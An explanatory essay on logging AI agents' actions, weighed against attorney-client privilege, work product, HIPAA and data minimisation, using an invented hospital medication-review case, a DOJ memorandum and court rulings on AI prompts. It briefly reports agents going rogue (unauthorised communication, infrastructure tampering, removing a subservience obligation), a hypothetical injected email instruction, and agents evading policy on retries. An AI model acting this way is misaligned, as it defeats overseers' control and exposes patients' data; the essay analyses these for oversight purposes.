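# Privilege, medical privacy and the limits of logging what AI agents do

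## What an agent log contains and which legal duties touch it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in steps. The model calls tools to take actions such as opening files, searching databases, sending email or making payments, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. The software around the model usually keeps a log of these steps. The most complete kind of log, the full transcript, contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, every tool call, the data returned and the final output.

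The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent and is responsible for that use. The provider is the company that runs the model, and it may hold its own copy of the inputs and outputs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to be using agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Deloitte said such governance requires, among other things, audit trails of complete action sequences.

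Anyone who has to check an agent's work would therefore like the full transcript. But the same transcript can contain confidential communications with a lawyer, patients' records and the personal data of people who don't know the agent exists. Some laws protect this material, some limit who may see it or how long anyone may keep it, and some may entitle an opponent in a lawsuit to demand it.

### An invented case: the medication review

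A nurse reports that a patient may have received the wrong dose of a drug. The hospital's patient-safety officer asks an agent, which runs on an outside provider's model, to find out whether the error happened and whether it affected anyone else. The agent searches the pharmacy's records, opens the charts of 40 patients who received the drug, and finds wrong doses in three of them. It then drafts a memo for the hospital's lawyer and writes an email asking the drug's supplier about the label on one batch.

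The hospital requires a person to approve outgoing mail. The officer rejects the first version of the email because it names a patient. The agent rewrites it without the name, the officer approves it, and the agent sends it.

### How a run produces its record

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent runs. The software keeps a list of messages, which starts with a system prompt (standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever the agent has stored from earlier sessions) and the user's request. The software sends the list to the model and appends the model's reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the software runs the tool and appends the result. It then sends the longer list back to the model and repeats the process until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a step limit.

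The message list is the agent's working memory and, once the software saves it, also the transcript. When an agent opens a patient's chart, the chart's text is added to the list, whereas a database query for a count adds only a number.

The model may write a reasoning trace between tool calls, working out what to do before it acts or answers. Not every log includes this trace. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but less consistently keep reasoning or the permissions under which an agent acted, because the software has to expose those explicitly. Watson, a tool in their survey, reconstructs likely reasoning afterwards from inputs and outputs. The reconstruction is a guess and shouldn't be treated as a record of what the model wrote.

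Agent logs can contain separate entries for approvals and failed attempts. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) says that in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, one type of event records whether a tool call was approved, denied or aborted, and another records each request to the model, including retries. OpenAI's agent-building toolkit records automatic safety checks and handoffs from one agent to another, according to its *Tracing module* reference.

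*Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that an auditor who sees only the final action cannot tell whether the agent followed policy throughout or got round it on a retry. The email that reached the supplier looks harmless, and only the earlier steps show that the agent first tried to send a patient's name. A requested action may also fail. In real coding sessions that Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied in *Soei*, 40 of 3,548 requested file changes never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would have shown them as done.

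The full transcript of the hospital run would contain roughly this:

| Part | What it holds in the medication review |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The hospital's standing rules for the agent, its list of tools, stored notes from earlier reviews |
| Instruction | The officer's request, with the first patient's name and the nurse's report |
| Reasoning trace | Which charts to open and why; guesses about the cause, perhaps including which member of staff slipped |
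| Tool calls and their parameters | Search terms, 40 chart numbers, the supplier's address |
| Returned data | Pharmacy records and the text of 40 charts, with diagnoses and notes that have nothing to do with the drug |
| Approvals and retries | The rejected email with the patient's name, the rejection, the second version, the approval |
| Output | The memo to the lawyer, the email as sent, a closing summary for the officer |

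A chat history would hold only the officer's request, the summary and perhaps a follow-up question or two. Khan and Kumar K S give some idea of how much more an agent log holds. Their 45 sessions contained 2,336 episodes in which a person started the agent, 20,577 tool executions and 102,233 raw records, or about nine tool executions and 44 records per episode. Those were programmers' sessions, and a hospital's ratio could differ a good deal.

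The user may not see everything that has accumulated in the log. What the user sees depends on the product and its settings, as Pirch and colleagues note, and sensitive data may sit in the intermediate steps. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives an example in which an agent ran a routine command to list the programs running on a machine. One program's command line contained a secret access key, so the key entered the transcript without anyone typing it and stayed there for later turns. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of their 45 sessions, though most of the 1,326 records involved were loose matches and the high-confidence ones contained five distinct keys.

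### Content and metadata

Engineers divide a log into content and metadata. Content consists of prompts, reasoning, the parameters of tool calls and the data that tools return. Metadata describes each step without recording its content, for example the time, the tool's name, the model, the duration or the type of error.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard from an open-source monitoring project, requires logs to record the type of operation and recommends including the tool's name, an identifier for the call and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). Instructions, messages, tool parameters and tool results are opt-in, and the standard warns that they may contain sensitive information. Software that follows it should leave this content out by default because of storage costs, regulation and the need to give different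 people access to operational data and user data. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the log.

Commercial products differ in what they record by default. Sentry, a widely used error-monitoring service, says in its documentation page *Data Privacy* that its agent integrations always send metadata and also collect prompts, tool parameters and results unless the customer turns that off. If two hospitals ran the same agent on the same 40 charts and neither checked its product's defaults, one might have the chart text in its monitoring system while the other had a list of tool names and times.

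Metadata can also reveal private information about people. Xia and Park use the example of a file path that contains an employee's name, a company and a document title about laying off someone called Bob. In the hospital, if 40 chart numbers are listed under the heading of a review of one drug, anyone who can look up the numbers can find out which patients took it.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well log cleaning works, using simulated data jobs for invented customers. A redactor that searched for patterns such as email addresses removed the obvious identifiers. A program that also allowed for variations in spelling and encoding still identified the right customer in 225 of 240 runs, from traces left in places like tool parameters and encoded notifications. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer from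 row counts alone in 97 of the 240 runs, under all 15 methods of preparing the log. Only three of the 32 candidates in each test had any records, so this result shows that the leak exists but is weak evidence of how often it would work on a real customer base. Removing certain counters stopped the leak in the version where this was tried.

### Where the copies sit

According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, records anything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output, in a plaintext transcript on the deployer's own machine. Only the operating system's file permissions protect it. The program normally deletes old transcripts after a set period. But if someone has saved a snapshot of the program's memory for debugging, that file contains the full conversation, and neither the automatic clean-up nor the command for purging data removes it.

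Most organisations also want agent activity in a central monitoring store. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains how a company can stream events from the Cowork agent to its security systems. Each event carries an identifier that links everything the agent did in response to a single prompt. If an outside vendor runs the monitoring store, a copy of the events sits on that vendor's servers.

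The model needs the message list to work, so the list is sent to the provider's servers at each step, including any charts in it, unless the hospital runs the model on its own hardware. How long the provider keeps it depends on the contract and the settings. Users can also choose to send more. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes an optional prompt to share a session, which uploads the transcript and the raw log file if the user agrees. The software first removes recognisable access keys but sends file contents as they are.

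The systems the agent called also hold records. The hospital's chart system will normally have its own entries for the 40 charts. The supplier has the email, and the hospital can't delete that copy. If the agent uses remote tools, each tool's operator sees the parameters and results of the calls it serves, and the operator of a gateway that routes all the calls sees all of them. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what such an observer could infer. They gave four language models the tool-call traces of 1,000 invented users, without the conversations, and asked for 17 personal attributes. The models were right 26% of the time when given the trace of one complete task, compared with 18% when they guessed with no trace. Linking four tasks by the same user raised accuracy to 33%. Parameters and results revealed more than metadata did. The gain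 is modest, and the models could almost never recover highly specific identifiers, but they needed no access to anything the user had typed.

Long-term memory and backups can also hold information from a run, and both are easy to forget. An agent may save notes in its long-term memory, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists, along with messages between agents, among the points where agents expose private data. A note that a patient was overdosed could then turn up in the system prompt of an unrelated task. If the hospital backs up its servers every night, deleting a transcript leaves the backup copies in place until they expire.

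### The four bodies of rules

**Privilege and work product.** Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer that served to obtain legal advice. It protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so the hospital could not hide three wrong doses by reporting them to its lawyer. The work-product rule partly protects material that a party or its representatives prepared in anticipation of litigation. An opponent with a strong enough need can sometimes get the factual parts, but a lawyer's own thinking has stronger protection. Disclosing the material or relying on it in court can end the protection, which is called waiver. The memo is the strongest candidate for privilege, because the 40 charts existed before anyone considered consulting a lawyer and the email went to an outsider.

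**Discovery.** In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant material that the other requests. The federal rule covers anything that is not privileged, bears on a claim or defence and is proportional to the needs of the case. AI records are not exempt, and K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026) advises companies to treat prompts, outputs and activity logs like any other electronic record. The duty binds both sides, as Morgan Lewis' *Evolving Discovery Strategies for the AI Era* (2026) stresses, so a patient who sues may have to produce their own chatbot conversations about the injury. A party that expects a lawsuit must also stop deleting relevant material, usually by issuing an instruction called a litigation hold. Losing evidence after that point is spoliation, which courts can punish. A judge can limit who sees sensitive material by making a protective order.

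**Health privacy.** HIPAA, the US health privacy statute of 1996, and the federal rules under it bind health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. They protect the identifiable health information these organisations hold, called protected health information (PHI). The rules restrict how organisations may use and disclose PHI, and for many purposes allow only the minimum necessary. They also require organisations to record activity in systems that hold electronic PHI. A hospital therefore has to keep some log, and it has to protect what the log contains, because an agent transcript that includes text from a patient's chart is PHI just as the chart is.

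**Data minimisation.** Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose, and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Several US states impose similar duties by statute, though their scope and exceptions differ. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) observed that agent logs may count as personal data when the agent can open files containing such data, and argued for limiting collection according to the risk of what the agent does. Minimisation favours deleting from the log the 37 charts in which the agent found nothing, but a litigation hold may forbid deleting them.

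### Who would want to read the hospital's transcript

The patient-safety officer wants the three findings and some assurance that the agent did not miss a fourth, which is hard to give without a record of what it read in the other 37 charts. The hospital's lawyer wants the memo, but would prefer to keep the agent's guesses about who made the mistake within the hospital. A harmed patient's lawyer wants those guesses most. If the hospital blames the label, the supplier will ask how the agent ruled out an error on the ward. Federal privacy officials may ask why the agent needed 40 whole charts and who else received them, and a prosecutor might want to know who approved what, and when. The hospital's security team and the provider's engineers may open the log for reasons unrelated to the drug, such as a suspected intrusion or a software fault. Any of the 40 patients might ask who has read their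 chart.

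## What overseers and prosecutors need a log to show

A log that satisfies the patient-safety officer may leave out what the supplier or a prosecutor will want, and when the agent runs, the hospital cannot know which of them will ask. For oversight, the safest course is to keep the full transcript. Four uses support keeping it, and they require different material and justify different retention periods.

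### Four uses of a transcript

**Catching misconduct during a run.** A monitor reads the agent's steps as they happen and stops the run if something looks wrong. The monitor may be a person, a set of fixed rules or another AI model. Metadata is of limited help to it. The hospital's two draft emails would leave almost identical entries, with the same tool and recipient, and only the text would show that one named a patient. The monitor also needs the earlier steps, because sending a spreadsheet to an outside address is harmless if it lists batch numbers but a serious breach if the agent filled it from patients' charts. The reasoning trace can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, although the trace can be incomplete or misleading.

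This use requires access to the content during the run, and perhaps for a few days afterwards so that someone can review the alarms. It is no reason to keep the content for years.

**Reconstructing an incident.** Suppose an agent's summary of patients who received a wrong dose leaves one out. The agent may have never opened that patient's chart, misread it, or read it correctly and then omitted the patient. Each of these errors needs a different fix. A list of tool calls is enough to check whether the agent opened the chart. If it did, investigators need the chart text it received and what it wrote next to tell whether it misread the chart or omitted the patient afterward. They can't rely on the current chart if someone has corrected it since. Running the agent again might not reproduce the error either, because a language model may take different steps when given the same request.

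**Assigning responsibility.** *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. It concludes that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three from end to end. This judgement is based on 89 sources rather than a survey of companies, but the difficulty is easy to see in the hospital.

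In ordinary software, the person who is logged in usually chooses the action. In the medication review, the officer made the request, the model chose the steps, the hospital's server held the password and the chart system received the query. The chart system's log may show only that the hospital's agent account opened 40 charts. To connect those 40 entries to the officer, the hospital needs a record of whose authority the agent was using, for which task and within what limits.

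An investigator also has to know where the agent's information came from. Surapani and colleagues separate the path that authority takes from the path that information takes, and note that an email inbox is part of both. The agent has permission to read it, and strangers can put text in it. If the supplier's reply had contained a hidden line telling the agent to attach the charts, and the agent had obeyed, the record of permissions would show only an authorised agent sending an email. Investigators would need the text of the reply to see that the instruction came from outside, which changes who is to blame. This is one of the better arguments for logging the data returned to an agent as well as its actions.

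**Improving controls.** Logs from many runs show where an agent has more access than it needs. If the agent opened 40 whole charts and used only the medication list in each, the hospital could restrict the tool to medication lists. To discover this pattern, the hospital would have to compare the returned data with the agent's later steps. A sample of runs would normally be enough, and the patients' names would rarely matter, so this use is the weakest reason for keeping everything.

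Companies may nonetheless face legal pressure to do this work. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that harm from agents will come to be considered a foreseeable risk, and that companies using advanced agents will be more widely expected to take reasonable protective measures. A company that has studied its own near misses is better able to show that its measures were reasonable.

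### The argument from hindsight

The main objection to logging only the details these uses require is that an organisation must choose them before the run, without knowing what incident may occur or what questions people will ask about it. If a hospital keeps too much, it can delete the surplus later, but it cannot recover details it did not keep.

Before the medication review, a careful hospital would probably have decided to log the doses, the chart numbers and the approvals. If the supplier recalls the batch a year later, a patient's lawyer might ask when the hospital could first have known about the label. The first sign might have been a pharmacist's remark in one of the 37 charts where the agent found no wrong dose. The chart would still exist, but the transcript would be the best evidence that the agent had the remark in front of it on the day of the review, and of how it responded.

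Real incidents suggest that questions about an agent's actions can come long after the event. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published in October, reported on cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. By then, a company that deleted its agent logs after 30 days could have had no record of the incidents left to examine.

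The questions can also be odd. A month earlier, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) had covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework. One of those incidents involved the removal of an "obligation to be subservient", which a log is unlikely to have a field for.

The most prominent reconstruction of 2026 concerns a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Riehl (2026) put the number of agents in the headline, *How did 1,200 OpenAI agents go rogue?* OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The account starts with sandboxing, the practice of confining agents to an isolated environment. It then describes how a message board emerged and was wiped and rebuilt, followed by the incident itself. It also examines how the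 agents' unauthorised communication began.

Investigators can't interview 1,200 agents afterwards and rely on the answers, so a chronology of this kind depends on what the systems recorded at the time. A list of final results would not have revealed a message board. The company whose agents were at fault also ran the investigation, which is a reason for some caution. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own report on the incident the same day, but outside checks like that are possible only if there are records to share.

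OpenAI also lists tampering with infrastructure among the behaviours it examined. If an agent can alter the systems around it, a log within its reach is weak evidence, however complete. Overseers therefore need a copy that the agent cannot write to.

A clear public case in which missing agent logs defeated an investigation is harder to find, partly because without a record people may never learn that there was something to investigate. The closest material concerns government officials who use AI, and it argues that a risk exists rather than reporting an incident. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that federal agencies that create no records of their AI interactions in effect shield their decisions from oversight. If an official relies on an AI system's analysis to refuse an application and keeps only the refusal letter,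 an inspector can read the decision but cannot see what produced it.

The hindsight argument is strong, but it sets no limit on how much an organisation should record. It would equally justify recording every telephone call in the hospital, because any of them might matter one day. It does support keeping more detail at first than seems necessary, and keeping it for longer where harm tends to surface late.

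### The Justice Department memorandum of 3 December 2026

Federal prosecutors now have instructions to look at this question. On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche sent Justice Department component heads and all US attorneys a nine-page memorandum on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. He issued it in coordination with the department's Super Intelligence Task Force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House on the subject.

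On 6 October, the Justice Department told its staff to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most circumstances (Goudsward, 2026, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that a footnote ties the term to the existing statutory definition of AI, so it does not imply unusual ability. That definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools, and very likely covers an agent that searches pharmacy records.

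Under the fifth of the memorandum's six principles, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of how people used its AI, including what they instructed, decided, warned about and did, and of the system's own actions. Most of these items are about people. In the hospital, they would include the officer's request, the rejection of the first email, the approval of the second, and any alert that a staff member saw and dismissed.

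Warnings matter because of the first principle, which Blanche states: using AI does not change the elements of an offence. Unexpected behaviour by a system does not by itself create criminal liability, and handing a task to an agent does not shield anyone from it. The question is still whether the responsible people had the state of mind the offence requires, such as knowing participation or, for some offences, wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth). A record of a warning and the response to it bears directly on that question, so it can help a company that acted on the warning and badly damage one that ignored it.

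Robinson reports that the memorandum includes illustrative questions for prosecutors. One is whether independent personnel can rebuild an agent's actions across systems and third parties. Another is whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

In these questions, "independent" suggests that the record has to make sense to people who did not build or run the agent. "Across systems and third parties" suggests that one good transcript may not be enough. To rebuild the medication review, an investigator might have to match the transcript against the chart system's access log, the mail server and any records the model's provider holds. That is only practical if the entries share identifiers or at least have accurate times. The preservation question is a problem for any log that is deleted on a schedule, unless someone can quickly stop the deletion.

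Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with some exceptions. Blanche uses it as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. They should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. The second question matters because a hospital could have its provider store nothing and still keep a full transcript on its own servers. A company would be in difficulty if it turned off the provider's copy, kept none of its own, and used the agent for something like payments or drug doses.

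Robinson notes that it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat retention choices that companies make to comply with privacy laws. A privacy reason ought to count in favour of the choice being reasonable, but it would be less persuasive if the company could have protected the data another way and kept a usable record.

*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance's cover page says it creates no new legal obligations and does not require any particular technology, testing method, record-keeping procedure or compliance structure. Blanche also says the department has no role as a general regulator of AI. A company that keeps no agent log therefore commits no offence under the memorandum, although other laws may require one.

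The memorandum can still affect what happens to a company under investigation. It supplements the part of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its lawyers, on compliance programmes in the prosecution of businesses, as well as a longer set of evaluation questions from the department's Criminal Division, which has covered AI risk since September 2024. Prosecutors ask whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. The last question is hard to answer without records.

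Several details of the memorandum favour companies that can document what they did. Prosecutors may give credit to a risk-based programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and Smalley quotes Blanche's statement that detection leading to timely repair and self-reporting can strongly support a finding that the programme worked. A company can hardly prove that it detected a problem without a record of when it did. Prosecutors should also examine what the company allowed the agent to do, who was responsible for oversight and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough by themselves, so the hospital could not rely on a sentence in its system prompt alone.

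Companies do have some protection, because under most statutes a finding that their controls are deficient does not by itself establish criminal intent. The memorandum notes limited exceptions, including the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering. It also mentions civil remedies such as the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. That Act matters to hospitals because they bill federal health programmes.

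Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said in the announcement from the Department of Justice (2026) that the guidance should make the department's assessments predictable. So far it does this only in part, because Blanche does not specify what form a reliable account must take or how long a company must be able to give one, and the task force may revise the document. A company could argue that a well-designed summary of each action is enough. But companies have to choose before any prosecutor has applied the test in public, and a cautious one will be inclined to keep the full transcript.

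### What the Singapore Consensus asks developers and deployers to log

A more specific list comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, the product of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles, the third of which is auditability. The contributors define this to mean that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it.

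They divide the work between the companies that build agents and those that use them:

| Who | What the companion report asks of them |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces; give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them |
| Deployers | Fit the logging to the setting; protect the logs and make tampering evident; use monitoring and alerts to support the response to incidents |
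| Whoever coordinates several agents | Keep the audit trails coherent across agents and organisations |

The guidance is unusually detailed about reasoning. The contributors want the trace to show how the agent broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In the hospital, this would help explain why the agent passed over 37 charts. It would also preserve any theory about a careless nurse that the agent considered and abandoned. Wang and colleagues found that many logging systems do not capture reasoning consistently, so deployers may be unable to meet this part of the guidance with the products they have.

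A separate principle, traceable identity, is that each agent should have a unique identifier and credentials limited in scope and duration, so that investigators can establish which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permission.

The Consensus is a scientific document and is not legally binding, unlike the logging duties for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act. Its auditability guidance also specifies no retention period. The Consensus is still good evidence of what a broad group of specialists regards as sound practice, and a lawyer arguing that a company's log was inadequate might well cite it. But its contributors approached the subject from a safety perspective. They ask for protected logs but don't say what should happen when a transcript contains a patient's diagnosis or a lawyer's advice.

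### The case against a complete log

A complete log is an attractive target for theft. The companion report draws on Google's guidance for securing agents, which treats logs as another point of attack because they can contain sensitive parameters and user inputs. The danger comes mostly from a transcript combining material that was kept apart. The hospital's chart system has one set of access controls, its lawyer's files have another, and its passwords should have a third. An agent with permission to use all of them copies what it finds into a single record, and anyone who can open that record can read the material without passing the separate controls. If the hospital stores every transcript in one place, a thief who breaks in once gets the contents of every run.

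Most of the people at risk have no say in the decision. The 37 patients whose doses were correct gain very little from having their diagnoses in the agent's log, and a leak would harm them. The same applies to the nurse whom the agent may have wrongly suspected. Better oversight can increase the risk, because each additional monitor, auditor or investigator also gets access to the secrets.

A more complete log is also harder to use. The coding sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied averaged more than 2,000 raw records. No patient-safety officer will read that much for every review, so the hospital would need software to search it, possibly another AI model that receives its own copy of the charts.

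Some lawyers conclude that providers should store nothing. Legal Tech News' *Nothing to Preserve, Nothing to Waive* (2026) argues that zero data retention should be a fundamental requirement for any AI system that handles client work, to protect both attorney-client privilege and commercially valuable information. The argument is persuasive about the provider's copy, which the law firm does not control and may not need, but it is a much weaker reason for the firm to keep no record of its own. If an agent sent a client's settlement figure to the other side, a firm with no log could not tell the client how it happened.

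## When privilege or work-product protection covers an agent's transcript

Suppose the patient in the nurse's report sues, and their lawyer asks for the transcript of the medication review. The hospital must hand over the relevant parts unless a rule lets it refuse, and the two rules most likely to help are attorney-client privilege and work product. They have different tests, so one may protect a passage that the other doesn't. US judges have been applying both to AI material since 2024, and their rulings don't all agree. Most of these rulings concern people typing prompts into a chatbot, so applying them to an agent that opened 40 charts on its own takes some guesswork.

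### The two tests

Attorney-client privilege has three elements. As Judge Jed Rakoff set them out in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), it protects communications

- between a client and the client's lawyer,
- that they intended to keep confidential and did keep confidential,
- for the purpose of obtaining or giving legal advice.

If any element is missing, the claim fails. Courts read the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them.

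In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees had told their company's lawyers during an internal investigation, but confirmed that the underlying facts remain open to questioning.

The federal civil rule on work product can protect a document that nobody sent to a lawyer, but only if the document exists because of the prospect of litigation. The federal appeals court for New York denies the protection to a document that would have existed in much the same form without that prospect.

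The two protections also differ in how a party can lose them. Voluntary disclosure to almost any outsider can waive the privilege. Disclosure waives work-product protection only if the material goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one, as Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti explained in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). The difference matters for AI because the provider is an outsider in most runs but seldom the opponent in the lawsuit.

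### The Heppner ruling

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write reports on his defence strategy. FBI agents who searched his home in November 2025 seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

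His lawyers claimed privilege, arguing that he had given Claude information from them, had made the documents to get their advice, and had later shared the contents with them. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff ruled for the government on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the privilege claim. He added that the claim wouldn't be helped by comparing a prompt to typing in a cloud word processor rather than talking to someone, because using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. Recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, in this case with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them.

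Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that Claude's users accepted, Anthropic collected their inputs and Claude's outputs and used them for training. Anthropic reserved the right to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators, and in connection with litigation, even without a subpoena. Notes that a client makes for his lawyers can be privileged if he keeps them private, and Heppner argued in effect that he had been making such notes, but he had first shared the equivalent of them with an outside company.

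Rakoff thought the third element, the purpose of getting legal advice, was a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the express purpose of talking to them. Rakoff held that because Heppner acted on his own, the element was met only if he was seeking legal advice from Claude itself. Claude disclaims giving such advice, and when prosecutors asked it about this, it told them to consult a qualified attorney. The disclaimer is fairly weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, since people ask chatbots legal questions anyway.

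If his lawyers had directed him to use Claude, Rakoff added, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a professional acting as a lawyer's agent. This refers to the Kovel doctrine, named after *United States v. Kovel* (1961). In that case, a federal appeals court held that privilege could cover a client's conversations with an accountant employed by the client's law firm if the accountant was there to help the lawyer give legal advice, but not if the client only wanted accounting. The court compared the accountant's role to an interpreter's.

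Rakoff's remark was about a hypothetical case, so it is not binding. Even if a lawyer told a client to use a consumer account under the same privacy policy, the lawyer would still have to explain how the exchange was confidential.

Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards did not help Heppner, because giving a lawyer an unprivileged document does not make it privileged. Rakoff added in a footnote that Heppner had waived privilege over any privileged information he had typed into Claude, because he had shared it with Claude and Anthropic. That reasoning could affect any organisation whose agent reads its lawyers' emails.

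The work-product claim also failed. Rakoff assumed for the sake of argument that Heppner had prepared the documents in anticipation of litigation. But he read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them. The documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner made them, although they affected it later.

According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the ruling depended on the consumer privacy terms and the absence of direction from a lawyer, and a change in either would change the legal analysis. That is probably too optimistic about the privacy terms, because a business contract that barred training and disclosure could resolve the confidentiality objection, but Claude would still not be a lawyer. Direction from a lawyer is more promising, because it could make Kovel apply and would also answer Rakoff's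 main objection to work-product protection.

### Rulings that protected AI material

The earliest of the main decisions is *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Lawyers for a group of authors tested ChatGPT before suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and used some of the results in their complaint. OpenAI wanted the rest, including the tests that had not helped the authors. Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) recounts that a magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over their account settings and failed tests, noting that OpenAI could not recreate the tests without the exact settings and prompts.

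District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him in August 2024. She held that the prompts were opinion work product, which covers a lawyer's mental impressions and legal theories, because counsel had written them and they contained counsel's impressions of how to interrogate ChatGPT. According to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024), she described the material as "virtually undiscoverable". The plaintiffs lost protection for the prompts that supported their claim, but McGuireWoods (2024) notes that the waiver did not extend to work product they had left out of the complaint.

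Sohyon Warner, by contrast, had no lawyer. She was suing the company Gilbarco, which demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case and argued that using ChatGPT had waived any protection. Patti rejected the demand on the same day that Rakoff ruled from the bench in New York. Patti held that the federal rule protects a party's own preparation, that a person without a lawyer can claim this protection, and that a party waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators somewhere in the background.

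Patti also found the AI material irrelevant, or so marginally relevant that producing it would be disproportionate. These were all alternative reasons, because he had already rejected the request as too late. The order is therefore somewhat weaker support for later litigants than many summaries suggest.

The Texas ruling, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, protected Kris Tate, who did have lawyers. *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect* (Schwegmann and Barnes, 2026) describes how Tate used ChatGPT during a commercial dispute, much as Heppner had used Claude. Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the conversations in private. On 3 June 2026, he held that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations in anticipation of litigation can be work product under Texas rules, and that using the tool had not waived the protection.

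Dorfman set limits on the protection, ordering the plaintiff to produce the pages that did not qualify and to disclose all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). Sharing such material can breach a protective order. Robinson's *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (2026) reports that a Kansas court found such a breach in a ruling of 2 December 2026, after a litigant gave an AI agent access to a folder.

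Justice Rhonda Fischer, a New York trial judge, decided *Assini v. Hayward* a day after the Texas ruling; *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) gives both dates. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed an AI provider for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs. Fischer blocked the subpoena entirely, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery*, and held that people who represent themselves can claim work-product protection for case preparation they do with AI.

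### Where the courts disagree

Some of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the facts. Lawyers wrote the prompts in *Tremblay*, so Rakoff would very probably have protected them too. Warner and the defendant in *Assini* represented themselves. If work product covered only lawyers' thinking, people who can't afford a lawyer would have no protection for their preparation. Heppner, by contrast, had lawyers and used Claude without being asked to.

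The Texas ruling is harder to reconcile with *Heppner* because the party had lawyers and, as Spencer Fane stresses, Dorfman protected the chats anyway. Rakoff and Dorfman disagree about who can create work product. Rakoff requires that a lawyer prepared or requested the material, or at least that there is a real risk it would expose the lawyer's thinking. Dorfman accepts material that the party prepared itself. Patti's reading of the federal civil rule supports Dorfman's approach, since the rule expressly mentions documents prepared by a party.

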